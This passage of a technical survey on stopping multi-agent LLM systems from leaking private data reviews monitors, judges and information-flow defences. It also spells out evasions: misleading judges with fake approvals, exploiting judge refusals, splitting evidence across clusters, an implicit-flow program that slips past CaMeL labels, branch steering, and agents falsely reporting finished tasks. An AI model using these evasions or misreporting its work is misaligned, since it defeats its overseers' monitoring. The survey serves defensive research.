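| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Improved rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The improved version used 69% fewer tokens than a full audit and caught most of the same runs. Its false positives would still be a burden where leaks are rare. If 40 of 10,000 runs leaked, it would raise about 29 real alarms and 588 false ones. The false-positive rate was 24.2% on another set of runs, which the researchers used to check the improvements, so the rate depends heavily on the kind of work.

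The recall also includes traces with harmful content that the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, refused to read, because Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm. Of the improved version's 59 correct detections, 14 depended only on a refusal. Without them, recall would be at least 55.6%.

In the one small test of exfiltration, an outside agent tried to get a group of agents to reveal the key to a vault. The system caught all ten attacks and raised no alarm on ten harmless runs, using 82% fewer tokens than a full audit. But the harmless runs did not include legitimate work with sensitive data, where false alarms are most likely. Ana's agents read a sensitive file and then write to an outsider every time they answer a supplier. A sequence rule would send all of these letters to the judge, and the result would depend on how well the judge could tell a permitted answer from a leak.

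### Collecting evidence across conversations

Even the whole trace of one run may contain too little evidence if an attacker spreads the work over several conversations or accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which hackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that looks for such connections while the agents work.

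1. An ordinary monitor reads each new request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system computes an embedding of the conversation and compares it with clusters of similar conversations from all users. The conversation joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations and drops duplicates.
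4. If the new request is suspicious enough, or if moderately suspicious conversations have accumulated in the cluster, a language model reads several of them together and decides whether to allow the request.

Few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of them take hardly longer than with an ordinary monitor.

The researchers mixed distributed attacks with harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks at false-positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%, while the ordinary monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.5%. To catch 85% of the attacks at this ratio, the new monitor had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations and the ordinary monitor 9.0%.

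These attacks were hacking exercises, not exfiltration of a company's data. The method needs several related pieces of evidence, so it would probably miss a single leak like Ana's. It might detect a leak if Delta asked five employees for small pieces of the sales figures over a month. The clusters would then hold extracts from all five employees' conversations, so the clusters belong in the inventory of places where private data can collect.

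*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) applies a similar idea within one conversation. Its prototype adds up the leakage over several turns, since each turn may reveal too little to trigger an alarm on its own. The paper tests credential exfiltration, but only on a small synthetic benchmark.

### Anomalies in the graph of messages

Some detectors look for the agent that behaves differently from the rest. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which represents each agent as a node and each line of communication as an edge. It learns from conversations without attacks, so it needs no examples of malicious agents.

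XG-Guard turns each agent's message into a vector **h**ᵢ that also reflects the messages of its neighbors in the graph. For *N* agents, the theme of the conversation is the average,

**p** = (**h**₁ + … + **h**_*N*) / *N*,

and an agent's anomaly score is the distance between **h**ᵢ and **p**. XG-Guard also computes a score for each token, in case a malicious phrase is hidden in an otherwise normal message, and combines the two. The token scores show an investigator which words contributed most. In one example they highlighted "find the personal details", though they sometimes highlight punctuation too.

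On attacks that misuse tools, for example to steal sensitive information, XG-Guard separated malicious agents from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.987 to 0.996, depending on how the agents were connected. After three rounds of messages, the attack success rate was 5–10% with the suspected agents removed, compared with 32–48% without removal. However, Pan and colleagues measured whether an agent was malicious, not whether private data got out.

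In those tests, XG-Guard always treated the three agents with the highest scores as attackers. In a clean run, the same rule would remove three innocent agents, so a company would need a score threshold instead. The method would also probably miss Ana's leak, because all her agents are discussing sales and Delta's order, so none of them strays from the theme.

Detectors of this kind may do worse against subtler attacks. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) reports that graph-based detectors had an F1 of 0.72 on stealthy attacks when the agents exchanged messages in regular rounds, and 0.38 when they worked at their own pace. The paper's own detector scored 0.94 and 0.93 in those two settings, but it needs the models' internal activations, which a company usually cannot access in a commercial model.

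*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines a graph of agents and tools with language-model judges. Before the agents start, a language model lists the normal paths through the graph and the paths an attack might take, and security staff correct the list. During a run, SentinelAgent judges each agent and message and checks whether the sequence matches a path on the list. If it finds a suspicious path but nothing wrong along it, a person decides.

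He and colleagues tried this on two systems, and SentinelAgent detected a data theft in each. In the first, an email assistant received a message asking what its user was doing. It opened the calendar and replied that he was at dinner with his wife. The assistant is supposed to consult the calendar for some replies, so the path alone could not distinguish this leak from normal work. SentinelAgent flagged it partly because the assistant had asked for more detail than its role required. In the second system, a file contained instructions to run a program that uploaded the user's files to a remote computer. He and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates, so these examples show only that the design can work.

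### How a judge can go wrong

Judges may give different verdicts on much the same evidence. Zhang and colleagues examined ten unsafe runs that the full audit caught and the selective audit missed. In five of them, the selective audit had also examined the relevant actions but rated them more mildly or found too few of them suspicious. The prompt matters too, since Agent-Sentry's judge missed many more attacks with a less careful one. Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings of each step for most of their models, which makes verdicts steadier but takes five times as many model calls.

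A judge may also lack a fact that decides the case. In the other five runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the rules had not passed the relevant action to the judge. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded only by the number of the button or link. The judge also receives a shortened version of long tool results, which might omit the part of the sales file that the draft used. Even the complete trace would not show whether Ana is happy for Delta to have the figure unless somebody had written that down.

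Without the facts, a judge may rely on how a trace sounds. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. None of the five language models it tested as judges had an AUROC above 0.65 on one large benchmark, apparently because they trusted confident closing messages instead of checking what had changed. The paper did not study leaks, but a compromised mail agent could also falsely report that it had removed the sales figures.

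Attackers can also write text meant to mislead the judge. During two months of testing, people with full knowledge of Brown and colleagues' monitor tried this with fake approvals and fake classifier results. Brown and colleagues report that the monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%). Testers could also delay its review by renaming files or changing their vocabulary, which put related conversations in different clusters. The researchers changed the monitor to consult several nearby clusters, but they accept that a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

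Attackers could also exploit the judge's refusals. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the judge refused to read a trace because the task was to take screenshots "silently", and accepted it once they removed that word. If a refusal let the action proceed, an attacker could avoid judgement by including text that triggers one. Blocking the action is safer, but an outsider could then delay Ana's replies by putting such text in an email.

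## Leaks through decisions, refusals and combined facts

Most of the methods described so far look for private data, or text derived from it, in what the agents send. But Delta could also learn something from which action the agents take, a request the system refuses, or two harmless answers that reveal a secret only when combined. Researchers have studied such leaks since Lampson (1973) asked, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, how to stop a program from passing on the data it works with.

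### The confinement problem

In Lampson's example, a customer gives private data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. The customer can stop the service from reading anything else, but the service may still pass the data it received to its owner. Lampson sorts the channels it could use into three types: storage, legitimate and covert.

| Channel | Lampson's example | Counterpart in Ana's system |
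|---|---|---|
| Storage | A temporary file, whose existence the owner can check | A note in shared memory, or a refusal that stays in an agent's history |
| Legitimate | The bill, which the owner has to see | The reply to Delta |
| Covert | The load that the service puts on the computer | The time that the reply takes |

A technical bulletin for Multics, an early operating system, describes a simple storage channel in which one process fills a shared table and another checks whether it is full. Agents that draw on a shared quota of tool calls could signal each other the same way.

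Lampson's rules for confinement also apply to groups of agents. A confined program must keep no memory between calls, and any untrusted program it calls must be confined too. Confining the writer agent would therefore achieve little if that agent could pass its draft to an unconfined mail agent.

### How much a decision can carry

Lampson estimated that even a bill in a fixed format could carry a few bits or tens of bits. Similarly, an agent's choice among *n* actions carries at most log₂ *n* bits. If the mail agent can answer now, answer tomorrow, ask a question or forward the email to a colleague, its choice carries at most 2 bits. Ten such choices carry up to 20 bits, enough for a six-digit code, which requires log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. All ten actions could look appropriate without containing any digits of the code.

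A leak reaches this maximum only if the agent uses all four actions equally often and the observer knows what each one means. An honest agent usually reveals much less. Still, if Ana's agents ask for faster delivery only when sales are unusually high, Delta can learn something useful from a single request.

These are implicit flows, in which data influences an action without appearing in it. CaMeL tracks some of them, as SPA does, by labelling the decision as well as the data, so it would block an email inside the branch "if sales exceed 4,000". Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe a way around this check. Their example is a variant of one that Fenton and Denning described in the 1970s. Adapted to Ana's case, it looks like this:

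```
flag = True
big_quarter = True
if sales > 4000:
    flag = False
if flag:
    big_quarter = False
if big_quarter:
    send_email(recipient="Delta", body="Thank you")
```

| | Sales of 4,100 | Sales of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| `flag` | False, restricted | True, public |
| `big_quarter` | True, public | False, public |
| Email | Sent | Not sent |

With sales of 4,100, the program changes `flag` in a branch that depends on the sales file, so CaMeL restricts the label on `flag`. The program then skips the line that would change `big_quarter`, so `big_quarter` keeps its public label. The last test uses only `big_quarter`, so CaMeL allows the email, and Delta can tell from its arrival that sales exceeded 4,000. The leak occurs because CaMeL restricts labels only in branches that the program takes, and here skipping a branch reveals the information.

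### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such gaps. Programs in it can prompt a model, copy or clear the conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation, which is the only thing a program can change as it runs. If a step that depends on restricted data would add to a less restricted conversation, the interpreter stops the run.

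The researchers proved that every program in the language satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI. This adapts ordinary noninterference to models whose output is partly random and to runs that may stop without a result. Let *μ* and *ν* give the probabilities of what Delta sees when sales are 4,100 and 3,000. They may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that the run does not finish. TIPNI requires some *ω*, with a total of at most 1, such that

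*μ* ≤ *ω* and *ν* ≤ *ω* for every outcome.

| What Delta sees | *μ* (sales of 4,100) | *ν* (sales of 3,000) | *ω* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short reply | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A long reply | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

This example meets the condition. If every run finished and the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3 in one case and 0.5 each in the other, *ω* would have to total at least 1.2, so the program would violate TIPNI. When every run finishes, TIPNI requires the two sets of probabilities to be identical. More generally,

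½ Σ |*μ* − *ν*| ≤ (*d*(*μ*) + *d*(*ν*)) / 2,

where *d* is the chance that the run does not finish. In the table, both sides equal 0.1.

The guarantee therefore still allows a small leak, because whether a run finishes can reveal information. The leak matters more if the system can try again, and the paper's other criticism of CaMeL is based on this. When a CaMeL program fails, perhaps because a policy blocked it, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter starts another attempt without the old labels. Each attempt can reveal one more bit, so enough attempts could reveal the whole sales figure. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes to the next attempt, but nobody has proved how much this helps.

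Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in their language, avoids the problem by testing its program on a simulated bank account until the program works, and only then using the real account. The table shows how many of AgentDojo's banking tasks Randori completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, labels always checked | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 70.8% |
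| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 37.5% |

These figures come from only 16 tasks, each run three times, with confidence intervals of ±19 to 27 points. Randori's score depends partly on endorsement, which lets a program mark chosen untrusted data as trusted. Without it, task completion fell by about 10 to 12 points with the two models tested this way. Endorsement also allowed the only two attacks that succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

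A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data cannot expose confidential data, whatever an attacker writes. The benchmark's attacks plant instructions and do not try to signal through the agent's choices, so only the proofs support the claim that implicit flows are blocked. The proofs assume that sources have correct labels and that every sink checks those labels. They also do not model time, so Delta might still learn something from how long a reply takes.

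### Branch steering

Untrusted data can also influence a decision. Suppose Ana plans to send a detailed forecast if Delta's email is urgent and a short acknowledgement otherwise. Delta can get the forecast by writing that the matter is urgent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. Control-flow integrity does not prevent it.

The problem is worse for computer-use agents, which operate websites by reading the screen and clicking. The planner cannot predict what a page will show, so it has to write branches for many possibilities. In one example from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, and the agent clicks it, which the plan allows.

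Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, measured the risk with a benchmark of 101 tasks. Attacks succeeded in 67 of 74 cases against an ordinary agent and in 65 of the same 74 against a computer-use version of CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance.

Their defence, COBRA, limits which sites each branch may contact, which tools it may call and what values it may send. It sets these limits before the agent reads any page. A separate program checks every web request and tool call against them, because a click alone does not show whether it opens a preview or confirms a payment. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and retained 97% of task performance without attacks. However, the researchers designed each group of attacks to test one of COBRA's own protections, and some of those protections, such as detecting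 altered tool descriptions, have little to do with branches.

COBRA does not check whether a branch's condition is true or how many times the agent performs a permitted operation. If Ana's permission depends on something that only Delta's email can establish, COBRA is supposed to ask her before it finalizes the plan. COBRA also does not address implicit flows, so private data could still determine which of two permitted branches the agent takes.

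### What a refusal reveals

Suppose Delta's email tells the agent to open a file called "Replacing Delta", and the file server refuses. If the error is "permission denied" rather than "not found", the agent can infer that the file exists and mention this in its reply. The reply carries no label from the file, because the agent never received the contents. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes this kind of leak and notes that many defences treat a blocked action as the end of an attack. An attacker could also try many file names and collect the pattern of refusals, or pass the result through a harmless tool before sending it.

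Chinaei's system, ARM, adds refusals to the provenance graph:

1. When ARM blocks a tool call, it records the blocked call as a node.
2. It draws an edge from that node to the next call, since the refusal may have influenced it.
3. Before it allows a call, it searches backwards for such an edge. If it finds one, it blocks the call.

ARM does not check whether the refusal influenced the model, so it is fast (under a millisecond) but imprecise. If an agent fails to open one file and then sends an unrelated email, ARM blocks the email. If the agent makes some other call before leaking data, ARM may miss the leak. As written, the algorithm also records the blocked email as a new refusal, which would seem to block the next call, and so on for the rest of the session. A practical version would need a way to clear a refusal.

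The evaluation has only three hand-built scenarios, and only one involves a refusal. Another tests untrusted text that passes through a formatting tool, and the third tests a contact record in which only the email address is untrusted. ARM blocked all three attacks, while a simple baseline that checks only whether a value appeared earlier in the session missed all three. Because Chinaei designed each scenario to show a particular difference between the two systems, the results show that the mechanism can work but not how often it would. The evaluation also did not measure false alarms on ordinary work.

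ARM also covers only a single agent. In Ana's system, the file server might refuse the records agent, which could then tell the writer agent that the file is off limits. Unless the record of the refusal travels with that message, the mail agent's call will have no edge leading back to the refusal. Other labels have the same problem at handoffs.

### Facts that are private only in combination

Delta might ask one agent how many sets of parts the company will order and another how fast the company expects to grow. Both answers, 4,500 sets and 10%, could be permitted. But if each pump needs one set, Delta can divide 4,500 by 1.1 and conclude that last quarter's sales were about 4,100. Labels don't catch this, because the join of two labels that both allow Delta also allows Delta, and Delta does the calculation outside the system anyway.

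*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* tests this kind of leak in 119 scenarios. Each agent holds a table that seems harmless on its own. For example, one table links customer numbers to names, another links them to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. Together, the tables reveal that a customer with no diagnosed heart condition has bought equipment to monitor his heart. The adversary receives a correct plan for combining the agents' answers, so the tests measure what the agents reveal rather than the adversary's skill at combining them.

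In each cell below, the first number is the share of sensitive inferences that the defence blocked, and the second is the share of harmless ones that still succeeded.

| What the agent uses to decide | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own data | 31.1%, 68.9% | 34.1%, 65.9% | 70.5%, 63.6% |
| Also a list of sensitive combinations and past queries | 29.8%, 64.4% | 39.1%, 73.9% | 92.1%, 64.0% |
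| Also an estimate of what the adversary knows and wants | 88.8%, 57.1% | 96.6%, 52.9% | 94.2%, 61.6% |
| List, past queries and several votes by the same agent | 97.1%, 57.4% | 92.7%, 61.0% | 81.1%, 65.6% |
| Votes by all agents, which share their histories | 86.5%, 70.2% | 89.9%, 69.7% | 88.0%, 66.3% |

In the first row, the two numbers for Qwen and Gemini each add up to 100%. This means both agents stopped sensitive and harmless inferences equally often, without distinguishing between them. GPT-5 did much better once it had the list and the past queries.

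The paper recommends voting by all agents, where a single vote is enough to block. This method's average across the two numbers in each cell is clearly the best only for Gemini. For Qwen it practically ties with several votes by one agent, and for GPT-5 two simpler methods score slightly higher. Even with all agents voting, the system handled both the sensitive inference and its harmless counterpart correctly in only 53% to 62% of pairs. The shared history also creates a new risk, because it collects in one place the answers that are dangerous in combination. A company that uses this defence should add the history to its inventory of channels.

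### Checking where a fact will go next

The agents in those tests answered an outsider directly, but facts can also accumulate inside a system as agents pass them along. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) introduces MAPLE-Bench to study this. The benchmark has 144 cases, each with four agents, one or two of which are compromised. Each case has 30 facts, 18 in a shared store and three private to each agent, and the task needs only seven. A disclosure counts as a violation if the recipient should not have the fact, or if the fact completes a forbidden combination of facts.

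Their defence uses a language model to judge each fact before an agent receives it, based on what information that agent already has and where the plan will send the fact next. In full-scope mode, the system withholds a fact if any later recipient should not have it. In auto-region mode, the system releases the fact but removes it from messages before they reach a forbidden recipient. The table gives averages for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge.

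| Protection | Violations per run | Forbidden facts seen by compromised agents | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 2.90 | 81.0% |
| Judge each release from memory, using the recipient's history | 10.47 | 1.58 | 83.3% |
| Judge every transfer separately | 6.11 | 0.99 | 80.7% |
| Auto-region | 1.49 | 0.35 | 80.0% |
| Full-scope | 0.62 | 0.16 | 77.9% |

Looking ahead helped considerably but used about 133,000 to 145,000 judge tokens per run. The judge's quality matters too. When Claude Haiku 4.5 also acted as the judge, full-scope mode reduced correct answers from 81.0% to 62.2%.

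Most of the improvement came from facts that agents passed to the wrong recipient, not from combinations. The method also needs a plan that stays fixed during the task, and the threat model excludes codes hidden in permitted messages. Ana's agents could use it to stop the growth rate from reaching an agent that already has the order estimate, if someone has listed that combination as forbidden.

### Measuring leakage along a chain

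Instead of listing forbidden combinations, one can measure how much the final output reveals about everyone's private data. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, do this for a chain of *N* agents. Agent *i* has private data *S*ᵢ and produces output *O*ᵢ. If the mutual information between the two is at most *ε*ᵢ, and the agents' private data are independent of each other, then

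*I*(*O*_*N*; *S*₁, …, *S*_*N*) ≤ Σ 2^(*N*−*i*) *ε*ᵢ.

With five agents that each leak at most 0.1 bits, the limit is 3.1 bits. An early agent's leak counts most because the factor doubles with each later agent. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that protection matters most at the start of a chain.

But the doubling comes from the bound and may not occur in a real system. Suppose each agent's other inputs are also independent of everything upstream. The information in the last output then has two parts: what it reveals about the last agent's own data, which is at most *ε*_*N*, and what it reveals about earlier data once the last agent's data is known. The second part cannot exceed what the previous output revealed, because an agent that processes an output cannot add information about data it never saw. Repeating this argument along the chain gives a limit of *ε*₁ + … + *ε*_*N*, or 0.5 bits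 in the example.

The measured leakage didn't double either. With LLaMA-7B on medical questions, the average estimated leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 0.70, 0.90 and 1.05 with three, four and five. Training the agents to leak less lowered the five-agent figure to 0.14, but it also lowered success on harmless tasks from 87% to 81%. The tests used only models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the method requires access to the model's weights. The assumption of independent data would also fail in Ana's company, where the sales file and the order forecast are closely related.

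### Removing, limiting or auditing a channel

Lampson would remove a legitimate or covert channel by letting the customer decide everything that goes into it, even the bill, much as a purchase order fixes a price in advance. Ana would have to choose the text and timing of the reply before any agent opens the sales file. Delta could then learn nothing about sales from the reply, but the reply also couldn't contain an estimate based on them. Leaks through refusals are easier to fix. The file server can give the same error for a missing file and a forbidden one, although this makes honest mistakes harder to diagnose.

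Removing covert channels can greatly reduce performance. Lampson mentions hiding a program's real behaviour by slowing it down or generating unnecessary disk activity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones imposes an unreasonable performance penalty.

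Lampson's less demanding alternative is to limit the channel's capacity. If Ana's agents can choose from only four fixed replies and write to Delta at most three times a month, their choice of reply reveals at most 6 bits a month. Somebody has to keep a single count for all the agents, and once the agents reach the limit, they must stop or ask Ana. The limit does not work for free text, since one ordinary sentence can carry far more than 6 bits. It also counts all bits equally, although Delta could learn from a single bit whether the company plans to replace it.

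Auditing leaves the channel open and records its use. For decisions, the log should include the alternatives and the data that the choice depended on. For refusals, it should include blocked calls as well as successful ones, as ARM's log does. For combined facts, the company needs a history of what each recipient has learned from all agents over a long enough period. Auditing doesn't interrupt ordinary work, but the log becomes a valuable collection of private data, and the audit may find a leak only after Delta has used it. A single decision may look normal, so the auditor may need many runs to find a pattern.

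## Combining the methods and testing the result

Labels that follow everything an agent has read will block a harmless letter to Delta along with a harmful one. A judge can tell the two letters apart, but if it reads every run, it will raise many false alarms for each real leak. The obvious way to combine the methods is to use the labels to select the flows that might be leaks, and have a language model or a person judge only those.

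A judge that can clear false alarms can also clear real leaks. When Cai and colleagues passed flows found by NeuroTaint to a second model, it cleared 8 that were real leaks. The alternative is a judge that can only add alarms. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a rule-based filter for tool calls, with a language model that reviews every action the rules have not blocked. Adding the model cut the share of missed threats from 6.4% to 0.3% but raised false positives from 2.1% to 4.8%. In a pilot, the model reviewed only the actions the rules marked as doubtful. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the increase in false positives.

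### A day with 10,000 runs

Suppose the agents at Ana's company complete 10,000 runs a day and 10 of them leak. A classifier catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 4% of harmless runs. The labels select 500 runs in which private data may have reached someone not allowed to read it, and all 10 leaks are among them. The last column covers the case where 3 of the leaks go through a channel the labels don't cover, leaving only 7 among the 500 selected runs.

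| Method | Leaks caught | False alarms | All alarms | Leaks missed | Leaks missed with an unlabelled channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on every run | 9 | 400 | 409 | 1 | 1 |
| Classifier on the selected runs | 9 | 20 | 29 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Block all selected runs | 10 | 490 | 500 | 0 | 3 |

About one in 45 alarms is real when the classifier is used alone. Using the labels to select runs first raises that to almost one in three, and the classifier has to read only a twentieth of the runs. It still misses one leak. A company that cannot accept that could block all 500 selected runs, but this would also stop 490 harmless ones.

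More generally, suppose the labels select *n* runs, including a share *s* of the *L* leaks, and the classifier has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. Then

leaks caught = *s* × *r* × *L*, and false alarms = *f* × (*n* − *s* × *L*).

The calculation optimistically assumes that the classifier does as well on the selected runs as on the rest. Harmless runs in the selected group also bring private data close to outsiders, so they look more like leaks than other harmless runs do. If the false-positive rate on these runs were 20%, the company would get 107 alarms instead of 29. In the worst case, all 400 of the classifier's false alarms would come from the selected runs, and the labels would reduce the number of model calls but not the number of alarms. A company should therefore measure the false-positive rate on selected runs separately.

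An unlabelled channel is hard to notice from the number of alarms. If the writer agent sometimes passes drafts through a shared folder whose files carry no labels, alarms fall only from 29 to 26, while missed leaks rise from 1 to nearly 4. Having the classifier also read 500 randomly chosen unselected runs a day would reveal one of the additional missed leaks about once a week, while adding about 20 false alarms a day. Putting fake private data in the folder and checking whether the labels select the run is quicker.

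### SafeFlow

SafeFlow, the system by Dai and colleagues, divides the work differently. Language models help assign the labels and describe what the agents are doing, and fixed rules make the decision. It has five stages:

1. **Label the request.** A word matcher, information about the tools and a language model choose from seven labels. Two mark protected sources, four mark risky actions such as sending data outside, and one marks untrusted text that could change the agents' plan. The model has to quote the words that justify each label.
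2. **Plan and propagate.** A model divides the request into subtasks. Ordinary code turns these into a graph and copies the labels along every message and handoff. If the sales file has a label for sensitive data, the draft inherits it.
3. **Reconstruct the context.** For each step, a model fills in a form with a summary, the labels, the evidence and any risky action. Code then lets a reversible step run and holds an irreversible one. The mail agent can prepare its email to Delta, but SafeFlow doesn't send it yet.
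4. **Check the whole workflow.** Code applies the rules to the complete graph. It releases a held action only if the task needs it, the recipient is authorised, and no forbidden path leads to it. Ana's email fails because a path runs from a protected file to an outside address.
5. **Record the reason.** SafeFlow saves the path, the labels and the condition that failed. This does not affect the decision.

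As written, the rules seem to block the email because of the path alone, so they would also block a reply containing only "Thank you, we will answer next week".

The fourth stage always gives the same verdict for the same graph and records. But models produce the records and may describe the same run differently the next time. Dai and colleagues call this conditional determinism. The guarantee holds only if the labels are right and the graph is complete, and the rules cannot recover a label that a model left out at the start. Ana's request to answer Delta does not mention private data, so her protection depends on the sales file having its own label. A missing edge has the same effect, because nothing then connects the file being read to the email being sent.

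The researchers tested SafeFlow on 440 harmful workflows from four benchmarks and compared it with three other defences. Of those three, GuardAgent had the lowest attack success rate in every row of the table.

| Attack | No defence | GuardAgent | SafeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests as the benchmarks word them | 69.3% | 27.5% | 12.7% |
| Weakest jailbreak (translation) | 74.1% | 28.9% | 19.1% |
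| Strongest jailbreak | 85.5% | 40.2% | 32.3% |
| Attacks adapted to hide evidence from the workflow check | 85.9% | 40.2% | 22.7% |

A jailbreak rewords a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. The rewording can also make the request harder to label, which may be why SafeFlow lost much of its advantage over GuardAgent against the strongest jailbreak.

GuardAgent reads only the prompt and the action that is about to run, while SafeFlow uses the whole workflow, so part of the difference in their results probably comes from SafeFlow's wider view. This is consistent with the limit on detectors that see only one fragment. SafeFlow also did worse when Dai and colleagues narrowed its view. Its third stage recovered the path from source to sink in 89.2% of harmful workflows when it could read everything upstream, but in only 63.5% when it could read just the local step, and attack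 success roughly doubled. Attack success also rose from 12.7% to 22.8% when only three of the seven labels could pass between agents.

The most relevant result for distributed exfiltration comes from a smaller audit of 86 harmful cases in which every step looked acceptable on its own. SafeFlow blocked 68 of them, including 28 of the 32 attempts to steal credentials.

SafeFlow wrongly flagged between 4.6% and 7.2% of harmless runs, depending on the benchmark. On the imaginary day with 10,000 runs, that would be about 460 to 720 false alarms. For the harmful workflows that it mistakenly released, SafeFlow added 2.4 model calls and 4.3 seconds. That delay is about half its average of 8.8 seconds and is probably closer to the delay for ordinary work. None of the workflows had more than ten steps, so the overhead for larger systems is unknown.

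### FlowSeal

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowSeal, in which ordinary code decides when a message needs checking and a language model decides whether it reveals anything. FlowSeal was built because defences written into an agent's instructions depend on the agent noticing that a request concerns private data. An outsider can disguise such a request as joint work on a document, and the agent may never start its privacy check.

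FlowSeal first needs a register of private records, with the owner of each and the people who may receive it. From this it keeps a taint set, a list of the records that might be in what the agent writes. Whenever the agent tries to send or share something, an interceptor between the agent and its tools follows these steps:

1. If the data owner has listed the recipient as trusted, it lets the message through. If the recipient is on a list of blocked addresses, it stops the message.
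2. For anyone else, it looks up the records in the taint set that this recipient may not receive. If there are none, the message goes out.
3. Otherwise, it gives those records and the proposed message to a separate language model, the content checker. The checker answers with one word, "safe" or "blocked".
4. If the answer is "blocked", the agent can rewrite the message or ask the data owner for permission.

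The content checker never reads the conversation, so Delta cannot influence it by arguing that the request is legitimate. In Ana's case, it would compare the draft with the sales file. It should block the figure of 4,100 pumps but allow "Thank you, we will answer next week", even though the writer agent had read the file. This removes the main drawback of labels, but the proof that FlowSeal keeps protected records from outsiders does not cover cases where the checker makes a mistake.

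FlowSeal puts every registered record in the taint set from the start, so the set filters out little, and the checker reads every message to an unlisted recipient. This helps in a system like Ana's, because the checker would still compare the writer agent's draft with the sales file if the draft lost its label on the way to the mail agent. But a company with thousands of confidential files cannot put them all in one prompt, so it would need labels to narrow the list.

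Shim and colleagues measured the share of private items that leaked. Their strongest new attack extracted 75.6% of the items from an agent whose instructions contained a detailed consent procedure, and 2.3% with FlowSeal. Across all eight kinds of attack, between 0% and 3.3% of the items leaked with FlowSeal. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the five other defences.

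They also switched off one component at a time. The leak rates below are for the attack that presents disclosure as joint work.

| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Consent procedure in the agent's instructions, no FlowSeal | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| Complete FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without instructions that explain FlowSeal to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
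| Checker always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The fifth row shows roughly how labels would perform without a judge. Leakage is almost as low as with the checker, but the agent completes nothing, because every recipient in the test was unlisted and no data owner answered requests for permission.

FlowSeal raised the cost per run from $0.092 to $0.109 and the time by 37%, mostly because blocked agents try again. More seriously, when the data owner was willing to share, only 32.7% of the authorised records reached the recipient with FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with the other defences, because the agent often did not ask for permission. At Ana's company, employees might look for ways around such a system.

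Shim and colleagues name several kinds of leak that FlowSeal can miss:

- a private value that the agent rewords or places inside a longer sentence
- a record that nobody registered, which caused one of the leaks in the tests
- a fact divided among several messages that each look safe to the checker

In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was zero, compared with 34.7% with another checker. But that test counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it could not detect the first kind of miss. All the tests used a single agent that handled private data, and none included prompt injection.

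### Tether against Auto Mode

Few studies directly compare labels with a judge. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does so for coding agents. Tether runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the file system and monitors its system calls. It uses these calls to infer what the command did, such as copying or uploading a file, and updates the labels. It then keeps the changes, and lets network requests out, only if a written policy allows them.

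For example, an agent uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because by then the report has inherited the inventory's label.

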